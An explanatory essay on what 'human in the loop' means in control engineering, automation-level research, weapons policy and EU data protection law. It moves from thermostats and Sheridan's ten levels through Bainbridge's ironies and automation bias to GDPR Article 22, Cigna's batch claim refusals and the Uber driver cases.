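# Humans in the Loop: What the Phrase Means in Law, Engineering and Weapons Policy

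## What a loop is, and what it means to be in it

"Human in the loop" describes a person's part in the working of an automatic system. The phrase comes from control engineering, where a loop is a specific thing that can be drawn on paper, and has spread to data protection law, road traffic law, weapons policy and the supervision of AI software. People now use it for such different arrangements that someone who learns a system has a human in the loop still knows fairly little about the system. The human may have to approve every action, may only be able to stop one, may review a file afterward, or may only have chosen the settings a month earlier.

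### The thermostat

Control engineers build machines that hold something steady, such as a temperature or a speed. IEEE's *Control Systems* describes the method as sensing the present state, computing a correction and applying it, over and over. A household thermostat is the most common example. In Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, it is 50°F outside and the thermostat is set to 55°F. At six in the morning the setting rises to 65°F. The sensor reading is now below the setting, so the control logic opens the gas valve, and the furnace heats the house faster than the house loses heat. The furnace shuts off when the room is slightly above 65°F and lights again when the room has cooled to slightly below. The loop is closed when the thermostat senses the temperature again, because the new reading includes the effect of the furnace.

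A heater on a timer has no such return path. It runs for its hour whatever the temperature, and engineers call that open-loop control. The same chapter puts numbers on the difference, using a car's cruise control. Each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each percent of slope takes off 5, so speed is y = 10u − 5w, with u the throttle angle and w the slope. An open-loop controller sets the throttle at one tenth of the desired speed r and never consults the speedometer. That gives y = r − 5w, and a car meant to do 65 mph drops to 60 on a 1% slope. A closed-loop controller keeps comparing the two speeds and sets u = 10(r − y), which works out at y = (100/101)r − (5/101)w. The slope now costs about a twentieth of a mile per hour. (On the level the car runs slightly under 65, a gap that engineers close by nudging the setting.)

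The controller can also be a person. A driver who watches the speedometer and works the pedal does the same job as the cruise control, and if the driver falls asleep, the corrections stop. This is the original sense of "a human in the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an American military lawyer's case against the phrase, traces it to a 1965 review for NASA by M. J. Pedelty. The review sorted control systems into closed loops without a human and systems with "a human in the loop".

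In everyday speech, someone who asks a colleague to "keep me in the loop" wants news and doesn't expect to act on it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues argue in *Humanwashing* (2026) that discussions of AI confuse this meaning with the other one, so that a person who only receives information sounds like one who controls something. They also object to the metaphor itself, because a robot's movement changes what its sensors read next, whereas the outcome of a loan decision, for example, does not routinely get back to the sources of the information used to make it. That seems right for a single decision but less clearly so for a long series, since an office that counts successful appeals against its decisions does get some feedback, though it is slow and patchy. The phrase will stay in use anyway, and it does little harm as long as "loop" is short for the process that leads to one particular decision.

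### In, on and out

In *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had helped shape American policy on autonomous weapons, described how people commonly use the terms. They say a human is "in the loop" when the machine performs a function for a while, then stops and waits for the human. They say "on the loop" when the machine runs by itself while a human watches and can intervene, and "out of the loop" when it runs by itself and nobody can intervene.

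Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, uses everyday examples. Someone driving a car with a manual gearbox through rush-hour traffic is in the loop. Someone who sets the coffee maker at night and goes to bed is out of it. Someone who sits up until morning to supervise the coffee maker, ready to step in, is on the loop. Barshi, who studies pilots and air traffic controllers at NASA, thinks being on the loop is by far the hardest of these positions to hold.

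*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a sharper test, which is whether the process would still produce a decision that takes effect if the person were removed. If it would not, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If it would, but the person watching the system could have prevented or changed the result, that person is a "switch" and is on the loop. Humans are out of the loop when no person can affect the particular decision once the system is running. Under this test, someone who clicks "approve" on everything without reading it is still in the loop, an awkward consequence that Baum and Laux accept.

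Writers on software agents have adopted the same three terms with much the same meanings, as in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026). Usage varies more elsewhere. In *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*, Leins and Kaspersen (2021) describe the human in the loop as someone who could halt the system, who by the gate test is on the loop. For Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, "in" means full control to start or stop the automation and "on" means control over its planning only. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) includes requirements, design, deployment and governance in the loop, and by that definition probably every system has a human in it.

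### The pilot and the missile

Even people who agree on the definitions can disagree about a case, because the label depends on where they draw the loop. The standard example is an air-to-air missile fired at an aircraft too far away to see. In Scharre's account, the pilot sees only a contact presented by a computer, typically from radar, and decides whether to attack based on its altitude, its airspeed, any friend-or-foe signal and the general situation. After launch, the pilot cannot recall or steer the missile. Some missiles carry data on the specific target, while others fly to a point in space, switch on a seeker and pursue whatever they find there that fits their parameters.

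Whether a human is in the loop "depends entirely upon where we draw the loop", according to an article in the magazine Providence about an air-to-air missile in American service since 1991. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to attack an aircraft, because no missile launches without the pilot's action, but out of the loop for the choice of a course to intercept it. The pilot can influence this second loop only in advance. Scharre explains that pilots choose when and where to launch so that only the intended target is in the seeker's view when it turns on. The pilot's place in the first loop is also open to dispute. DiNapoli notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a human who only gives the initial order to be out of the loop.

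DiNapoli makes the same point outside weapons with adaptive cruise control, which brakes by itself behind a slower car. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving, which includes steering and deciding to switch the system on, but on the loop if the process is only keeping a distance from the car ahead. Engineers would expect the answer to depend on the process chosen, since the furnace in the thermostat's loop has parts that are themselves feedback systems, and no single one of those loops is considered the real one.

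### Four questions to put in place of the label

Writers can make the phrase clear by saying which loop they mean and what the person in it can do. Four questions cover most of this: which decision is at issue, when the person comes in, what power the person has, and what happens if the person does nothing. People tend to skip the last question, which distinguishes systems that require approval before acting from those that proceed unless someone objects. A design can switch between the two without any visible change to the person's job.

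Six powers turn up again and again in law and engineering.

| Power | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise | Says yes before anything happens | Nothing happens |
| Veto | Says no before the action takes effect | The action goes ahead |
| Override | Replaces the system's output with a decision of their own | The output stands, or waits for a signature, depending on the design |
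| Stop | Halts the system while it is running | The system carries on |
| Set limits | Fixes goals, targets, area or duration in advance | The system runs under the limits it already has, or never starts |
| Review afterwards | Examines a decision that has taken effect, and may reverse it | The decision stands |

A person who authorises is in the loop, and a person who can veto or stop is on it. A person who can override may be in either position. Sources use different prepositions for the powers in the last two rows, reviewing afterwards and setting limits. *How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) proposes "putting humans in the loop only on appeal", which is review afterwards. Baum and Laux file periodic review of a system's logs under "on the loop", and a British military training card, *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, calls review afterwards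 "after-the-loop". Baum and Laux treat setting limits as a further form of being on the loop, while *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) classifies a system that acts alone after "some initial guidance" from an operator as "out of the loop". The sources don't disagree about what anyone can do, but a reader can learn that only from the name of the power, not from the preposition.

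### When a veto comes too late

A veto works only if there is time to use it. The condition is simple:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time before the action takes effect

Suppose a payment system shows each transfer on a screen and sends it 8 seconds later unless an operator cancels it. The operator needs 5 seconds to notice that something looks wrong, 4 to decide that it is wrong and 3 to find and press the button. (These numbers are invented.) That takes 12 seconds, so the money leaves 4 seconds before the operator can stop it. The operator is out of the loop for that transfer, even though they formally have a veto.

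Lengthening the delay to 15 seconds restores the veto with 3 seconds to spare, but only for transfers that arrive one at a time. If two suspicious transfers arrive together and the operator reviews them in turn, the second review ends after 24 seconds, too late to stop the transfer. The operator therefore has to be able to finish within the delay even at the busiest moment and on slower days, so the average response time is little help in judging whether the veto works.

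In some real cases a person has time to intervene, and in others they don't. Leins and Kaspersen recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of nuclear attack to be a false alarm. By their account he had 30 minutes, whereas automated systems now decide in milliseconds. Emergency braking in a car is over before the driver could object, and Baum and Laux conclude that the driver's only real influence is to adjust the trigger distance or sensitivity beforehand, which counts as setting limits in the table. People can also be slow to notice that something is wrong. Scharre points out that the operators of an automatic air-defence system may not know it is malfunctioning until it has fired at something it should not have.

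If an action must happen too soon for anyone to approve it, nobody can veto it in time either. This is a problem for a common piece of advice. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations* recommends approval for decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, and a supervisor on the loop where people may be too slow to decide. When there is no time for approval, the supervisor cannot prevent the first action but can still stop the system before a later one, and that power may be well worth having.

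Time alone is not enough either. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the person needs the authority and skill to intervene and a correct understanding of the situation, and that some available intervention must address the risk at that moment.

### A clerk who signs refusals

Outside cockpits there is often no countdown, and the four questions have different answers. In a benefits office, for example, software might read each claim and recommend refusing some, and a clerk might then sign the refusals.

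The decision is the refusal of one claim, and the clerk has no say in the rule the software uses to pick out claims. The moment comes after the software has made its recommendation and just before the letter goes out. The power is to authorise, since no refusal counts without the clerk's signature. The signature line doesn't show whether the clerk can also override the recommendation by granting the claim.

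If the clerk does nothing, neither a refusal nor any money goes out. For the claimant this is much like a refusal, except that there is no letter to appeal against. Suppose the office is short of staff and changes one setting so that unsigned refusals go out after five working days. The clerk has the same button as before, but the clerk's power is now a veto rather than an authorisation. The time condition therefore applies, with the backlog as the constraint instead of the 8 seconds.

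Under either setting, the clerk may be a nominal reviewer, someone who formally decides but lacks the time, information or authority to decide differently from the system. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval becomes a formality when the reviewer lacks meaningful evidence, time to weigh it, standing to intervene or a way to change the result. If the clerk's screen shows a risk score but no file, the evidence is missing and the signature is worth little, although the clerk is still in the loop by the gate test. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the EU's AI Act as requiring that high-risk systems have a human who is able to override them, not merely one who is present.

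The clerk's power is separate from the office's reason for having a clerk. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) stress in *Humans in the Loop* that regulators can choose among many roles for the human. A clerk who is there to catch the software's mistakes needs the file, but one who is there so that a named official answers for the refusal might manage without it. Laws and official policies often state only the power or only the purpose. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing", and on Baum and Laux's reading of the wording, the test is whether a human was present in the decision chain. The wording doesn't specify what the human is for. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons does state a purpose, requiring designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force",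 but it doesn't fix whether they do so by authorising each attack or by setting limits beforehand. An auditor who knows only the clerk's power can establish that the clerk was free not to sign, but can't judge whether the clerk did the job until somebody has said what the job was.

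## Control engineering and levels of automation, from 1951

### Fitts's list

Once machines could do part of a person's job, engineers had to decide what the person should still do. Air traffic control reached that point around 1950, when the American board that planned air navigation paid ten psychologists to study how controllers and equipment should divide the work. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, set out four possibilities. The equipment could do everything. It could do everything while a person monitored it and took over in an emergency. It could do most of the work and leave some critical functions to people. Or people could stay in charge, with better displays and computers to help them.

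To help planners choose, the psychologists compared people with the machines of the day. People were better at detecting faint light and sound. On a dark night, the eye can see a match flare 15 miles away. People were also better at perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly. In one test, pilots who were disoriented when they came out of a blindfold took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin correcting the aircraft from its instruments. Machines were also better at applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction, computation, and doing many things at once.

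This comparison became known as the Fitts list and later as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Legal scholars have since named a trap in regulation after the nickname. Designers have often used the list to assign each task to whichever side does it better, though Fitts and colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers might build. The list of things humans do better has indeed shrunk since they wrote that no machine could reason inductively. In 1963, Nehemiah Jordan objected to the comparison itself. He argued that if people can describe a task exactly enough to score a human and a machine on it, they can build a machine to do it, so the list tends to push the human out of the system.

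The advice Fitts and colleagues gave on monitoring has aged better. People with long stretches of nothing to do become inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, and someone who takes over in an emergency needs to know what the traffic was doing just beforehand. A human monitor therefore has to stay alert all the time, in one of the jobs where that is hardest. Fitts and colleagues proposed that equipment should instead monitor the controllers and, for example, prevent them from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. The chairman of the committee behind the study warned in his foreword that readers might dispute this, and the psychologists listed it as a hypothesis that still needed testing. They doubted that people could do the monitoring job that later writers call being "on the loop".

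They also wanted experiments on whole systems, with real operators at the controls and a traffic load that the experimenter could set and repeat exactly, which meant simulating much of the rest of the system. Engineers came to call this man-in-the-loop simulation, now usually human-in-the-loop simulation. The phrase has a different meaning there, because the person is a component under test and has no power over anything outside the simulator. An Air Force report that drew on a chapter by Fitts organised its advice on designing controls around a similar idea, "man as a link in a control system".

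### Supervisory control

A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and come back. People who steered a robot arm through a delay like that moved it a little, stopped, and waited to see what had happened. In 1967 William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan of MIT proposed putting a computer at the robot's end that could manage short stretches of work by itself. The person would give the computer goals, watch, and step in if something went wrong. Ferrell and Sheridan called this supervisory control.

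T. L. Brooks, a student in Sheridan's laboratory, built an example called SUPERMAN in the late 1970s. To teach the arm to take a nut off a bolt, the operator recorded a series of positions and instructions: grip the nut, turn it half a circle, and pull. If the pull met more than a certain force, the nut was still on, and the arm repeated the turn. The operator could then run the whole routine with one button. The operator set the limits in advance and did not approve individual turns, but could take back control of the arm by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control stick.

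Jobs of this kind spread far beyond robot arms. According to the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), 15 years of automation had created more and more jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

### The ten levels

The best-known scale of automation comes from the same laboratory. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and included a table of ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. The original table fills three pages, and most people know it from condensed versions such as this one, which also lists the power each level leaves to the person.

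| Level | What the computer does | The person's power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing until the person has decided; it may then carry out the order | Authorise |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options | Authorise |
| 3 | Helps with the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | Authorise, override |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | Authorise, override |
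| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Authorise |
| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it | Veto |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports what it did | Review afterwards |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports if the person asks | Review afterwards, on request |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports if it decides the person should know | Review afterwards, if the computer reports |
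| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | Review afterwards, if the computer reports |

The person is in the loop at levels 1 to 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop from level 7 up, unless some other control lets them stop the machine. Between levels 5 and 6, the person goes from authorising an action to being able to veto it. The benefits office made the same change when it let unsigned refusals go out. The computer chooses the action at both levels, so the difference is easy to overlook in a demonstration where the operator always answers.

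At level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated the level in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, giving the human only a restricted time to veto. If that time is too short to use, a level 6 system is in effect a level 7 system, despite the veto.

The label "Review afterwards" overstates human control in the top four rows, because hearing about an action doesn't undo it. The scale also has no row for stopping a machine partway through a job or for setting its limits beforehand, although the operator of Brooks's arm could do both. Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

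### Four stages

A single number doesn't show which part of the work the computer has taken over. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate any of these heavily and leave the others to a person. The researchers wanted designers to judge each choice first by its effects on the person, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. For future air traffic control, they favoured heavy automation for gathering and analysing information, but much less for high-risk decisions.

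The collision avoidance system on airliners, TCAS, is a convenient case because its stages are easy to separate.

- **Gathering.** The equipment queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second, with no help from the pilot. This stage is fully automatic.
- **Analysing.** It calculates how soon each aircraft will come closest and whether it is a threat, again by itself.
- **Choosing.** It picks one manoeuvre, such as a climb, and announces it roughly 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. That is level 4, since the pilot may or may not carry it out.
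- **Doing.** On most aircraft the pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand, which is level 1.

The pilot is in the loop, because the aircraft doesn't climb until the pilot acts. But international rules require pilots to follow the instruction, even against an air traffic controller's order, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, so in practice they have much less power to override it than at an ordinary level 4. On some Airbus models the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre itself. The equipment then gathers, analyses and chooses exactly as before, but the pilot has the power to stop the climb rather than authorise it. Assigning the whole system a single level would leave out some of these facts.

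### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that a division of work can look sensible on paper and still leave the person with a job that nobody could do. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks.

Her argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. In practice they have to watch the automatic system and either take over when it fails or call someone who can.

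Taking over from an automatic controller requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings around the target. After a long spell of watching the controller, an experienced operator may have lost this skill. Operators' knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and they can build it up only by acting and seeing the results. They also need to know the plant's current state. Operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it, but in an emergency there is no time for this. Since a takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

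This makes the time condition for a veto harder to meet than it looks. The time a person needs to decide varies, and probably grows as the automation improves and the person has less to do.

Bainbridge thought watching was no easier. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers can require a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more serious problem is that the operator has no good standard for judging a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator does, and can at most ask whether its decisions seem acceptable.

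Fitts and colleagues had noted that a pilot who relied on the autopilot might lose some manual skill, but they set the problem aside. Bainbridge saw it as a reason to think their list was insufficient, because dividing tasks by who does them best ignores how people will stay good at the tasks they keep. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

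Bainbridge reported no experiment of her own. The comparison of experienced and inexperienced operators shows that skill matters, but not how fast operators lose it when they only monitor. Some people at the time also worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which would have hidden the problem until those operators retired. Bainbridge acknowledged limits to her argument, since frequent alarms keep operators in practice and a plant that is cheap to shut down can shut down automatically.

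She suggested that operators run the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. (In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let their pilots fly by hand more.) She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, rather than compensate for a growing fault until it is beyond control. A failure that would develop within seconds needs an automatic response, and if no reliable one exists and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. She saw little point in an operator who merely carries out a computer's instructions, since the computer could activate a more reliable device. That objection applies fairly well to a pilot who must obey TCAS, though the pilot can still refuse an instruction that would endanger the aircraft.

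Jones extends the argument to legislation in *The Ironies of Automation Law* (2015). In her five case studies, which include railway safety and automated phone calls, lawmakers and courts tried to protect something by simply adding a human to the loop or removing one, and ended up protecting it less.

### The first experiments

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of Bainbridge's argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with an expert system, a program that recommends choices from stored knowledge. The experiment compared five levels of control: no help, recommendations only, a system that acted only if the participant consented, a system that acted unless the participant vetoed the action, and full automation. Then the expert system failed and the participants had to decide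 alone.

Participants in Endsley and Kiris's study took longer to decide after full automation than after working by hand. They still took in the basic information but understood less of what it meant. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels of control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on a problem to passively receiving its solution.

"Out of the loop" has a different meaning in this research. It describes someone who has lost track of the situation, whatever powers they hold. Even a supervisor with a working veto may be out of the loop in this sense.

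Endsley and David Kaber followed up with a study of 30 participants doing a fast-changing control task, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Automating the "doing" stage helped performance most while the automation worked but hurt recovery when it failed. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone, so keeping a person involved was not always better.

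The same year, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published *Does automation bias decision-making?*, which studied how people act when reliable evidence contradicts a computer's advice. They gave 80 students a simulated flight task with gauges to watch. Half of the students also had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and recommended what to do. The aid was usually right, and the students knew that the gauges always were.

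When the aid failed to mention an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. Skitka and colleagues called these misses errors of omission. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following its recommendation about 65% of the time when the gauges contradicted it. Researchers call both kinds of error automation bias.

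The students had only a little training, but airline pilots made both kinds of error too when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested them in a simulator a year earlier. Pilots who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down even though other instruments showed it running normally, and many later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared.

The 59% and 65% figures apply only to moments when the aid was wrong, so they can't show on their own whether the aid was worth having. They are still the relevant figures for anyone who wants the person as a backup, because a backup has errors to catch only at those moments.

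### The dispute over levels

By 2012 many other scales had been derived from the ten levels, and the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's outside scientific advisers, wanted to drop them. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the board's report, reviewed department-funded studies of levels and found them of little help to designers. The board thought they put too much attention on the computer and too little on how the computer and its operator work together. The right division of work also changes during a mission. A drone, for example, may need little supervision on the way to an area and a great deal once it arrives. The board recommended that designers instead state which mental tasks fall to the person and which to the computer, for each phase of the mission and each echelon of command.

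Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and colleagues criticized the idea more broadly in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). They argued that autonomy has more than one dimension. A machine may be able to do a task without help but not be free to choose whether to do it, or be free to choose but need help, so two machines at the same level may have little in common. They also argued that more automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it, and often adds tasks such as coordinating with the machine.

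Endsley replied in 2018 that the level of automation remains a central choice in any design. Defenders of levels could also cite a 2014 analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues, which found that more automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but with worse performance when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. If that pattern holds generally, designers can use levels and stages to anticipate a problem that won't appear in ordinary operation.

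It may not hold in real control rooms. Kaber opened a special journal issue on the question, which EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* covered for engineers. In their response to him, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that researchers should move away from constrained, artificial tasks. They also agreed that models of automation based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, which would explain why the predictions differ from real-life observations.

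The critics seem right to object to giving a whole system a single number, as TCAS shows. Their case is weaker against the distinction between levels 5 and 6. A designer who follows the Defense Science Board and lists every function still has to record whether the machine waits for a person's answer and what it does if it gets none. The scale can serve that purpose without predicting anyone's performance.

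Engineers in 2025 and 2026 still use much of this work. Whole-system levels are most visible today in the car industry's scale of driving automation. Designers of AI agents, programs that carry out many steps by themselves, have their own scales for how the user's role changes as the agent gets more freedom. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that these scales leave out the mental effort each change demands of the user. Drawing on Bainbridge, the out-of-the-loop problem and automation bias, they argue that long use of agents weakens the abilities a person needs to oversee them. Theirs is a position paper that relies partly on users' own accounts of losing attention, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is. Its recommendations include building deliberate pauses into the software, rotating reviewers and preserving reviewers' skills.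 Bainbridge wanted something close to the last of these for process operators.

The advice that machines should monitor people has also been applied in EU law, which now requires new cars to have systems that warn drowsy or distracted drivers.

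## The right to a human decision, from 1978

In 1978, the year Sheridan and Verplank published their ten levels, the French parliament passed a law on computers and personal files. While engineers had been asking how a person could supervise a machine, the law dealt with people whom a machine had assessed and who might want a human to decide instead. Support for such a law had grown since 1974, when *Le Monde* revealed a government plan to link official files through a single identity number.

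Article 2 of the law limited the use of automated personality profiles. A court could not base a judgment of someone's conduct on such a profile, even if the judge also weighed other factors. Public offices and private firms could use one, but not as the sole basis for a decision. Article 3 gave people a right to know and dispute the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

The weaker of the two limits spread to the rest of Europe. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive required member states to give people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on" automated processing. The right covered decisions with legal or other significant effects that rested on an evaluation of, for example, someone's creditworthiness or performance at work. When the European Commission explained a draft in 1992, it warned that a computer's result looks objective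 and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight, a problem psychologists would soon study as automation bias. Article 15 addressed this problem rather badly, because it stopped applying once a person took a real part in the decision.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018 and kept the word "solely" in its version of the rule, Article 22.

### What Article 22 covers

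*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, gave the EU's Court of Justice its first chance to interpret Article 22, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. The Court held that the article's first paragraph applies only if three conditions are all met.

There must be a decision, a word the GDPR doesn't define. The Court read it broadly, partly because the regulation's preamble says a decision "may include a measure". The decision must also rest solely on automated processing. Such processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate things like a person's reliability, health or behaviour. The decision must also have legal effects on the person or affect them "similarly significantly". The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

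Article 22 is worded as a right, but the CJEU treats it as a prohibition, so a firm can break it even if nobody objects. A firm may still make a solely automated decision in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Tighter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The Court held that a national law under the remaining exception must provide for these same rights.

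A human can therefore be involved before the decision or after it, with very different legal results. Suppose two banks use the same software to assess loan applications. At Northbank, a loan officer is in the loop, considers every refusal that the software recommends, and can grant the loan instead. If that review is meaningful, Article 22 doesn't apply. At Southbank, the software sends out refusals by itself under the contract exception. An applicant can then ask for an employee to look at the case again, but the refusal stands if they don't ask.

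Northbank's applicants have no right under Article 22 to have their refusals reviewed. That is reasonable if the officer considered their applications properly the first time. If the officer just clicked through a list of refusals, the applicants have lost the right to a review without ever getting proper human consideration.

This is why critics often object that the word "solely" rewards a firm for adding a signature. At a wage of €30 an hour, a 12-second review costs 10 cents (the wage and review time are invented). For that amount, Northbank would avoid needing an exception and taking on the duties that come with one. If a human's mere presence were enough, as Baum and Laux read the wording, the law could not prevent this.

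### The regulators' test

Europe's data protection authorities answered this question in guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. According to the summary by Metikoš (2023) in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a decision is solely automated if no meaningful human intervention takes place. The intervention must be more than symbolic, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines also expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant data.

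Authority to change a decision is more than the power to block it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) expresses this difference mathematically. It models the software as a program that pauses at some points to consult a person. It calls a consultation "real" only if the program could still produce more than one output afterwards, not counting a halt with no output.

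Chiodo and colleagues use a route planner as an example. If it offers the driver a single route to take or ignore, it makes no real query, because the route depends only on the starting point and destination. They call the driver's role trivial monitoring. If the planner offers several routes and the driver picks one, it makes exactly one real query, and the driver's choice is the output. They call this endpoint action. If the planner repeatedly prompts the driver for information, such as when the driver needs to arrive and who else is coming, and uses the answers, it makes many real queries. They call this involved interaction.

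A loan officer who can only sign a refusal or leave it unsigned is in the same position as the driver with one route. This arrangement fails the regulators' test because the officer can't approve the loan instead. The test doesn't distinguish between an officer who picks an outcome at the end and one who works through the file with the software. Chiodo and colleagues criticise Article 22 for not accounting for these different kinds of involvement. They favour more involved interaction because it gives the person more chances to spot a problem, though they accept that it makes the result harder to predict.

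The regulators' test doesn't set a minimum time for a review either. A firm can give a qualified employee full authority and access to every document, and then assign that employee more cases than anyone could read.

### 1.2 seconds a claim

The best-known example of this problem comes from Cigna, an American health insurer. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, described a system called PxDx, which compared the test or treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses Cigna accepted for it. When the two didn't match, a company doctor signed off the refusal, usually as part of a batch. Company records showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took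 10 seconds to submit 50 refusals at a time.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap procedures, and that the review doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment. It also said that the software is a simple tool for matching codes and doesn't use AI.

The reply is right that an average doesn't show what a doctor did with any particular claim, and that a patient who has already had a blood test is in less danger than one waiting for surgery. But a refused claim can still leave the patient with a bill, and the simplicity of the software has no bearing on whether the doctor read anything. If the reported figures are right, these doctors were nominal reviewers, because they didn't have time to open a patient's file. They had a doctor's training and the formal power to authorise or withhold each refusal, so an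 auditor who checked only those two things would have passed them.

The GDPR didn't govern these American claims, but a similar arrangement in Europe would be hard to defend under the regulators' test, since nobody can consider all the relevant data in 1.2 seconds. An outsider would first have to find out how long the reviews took, which in Cigna's case required internal records.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

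The drivers who sued Uber had no such records, and they won partly because Uber produced so little evidence. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, with the support of a British union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union. One case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud.

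According to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and that two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision. Uber also said its internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's output. The lower court had accepted this explanation. The Dutch law firm De Clercq reports that the court found meaningful human intervention because closing an account took a unanimous decision by two employees.

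The appeal court asked what the employees had actually done, and Uber said that the team, based in Kraków, had investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary, the court found that Uber hadn't shown this was much more than a symbolic act. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, then closed or restored the account based on the conversation. Three of the four drivers won on Article 22. The fourth lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account. BDK Advokati reports that the court found this enough to make real human intervention plausible.

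The ruling is a substantial answer to the objection about signatures, because Uber lost despite having two signatures for each closure and a written procedure. The court in effect put the burden on the company to show that its reviewers did something, which makes sense because only the company has the records.

The interview is a less convincing dividing line. A reviewer could study a driver's trips for an hour without calling anyone, and another could read out a script and close the account regardless of the answers. Still, an interview can add information the software lacked, such as an innocent explanation for an odd route, and it leaves a record that a court can examine.

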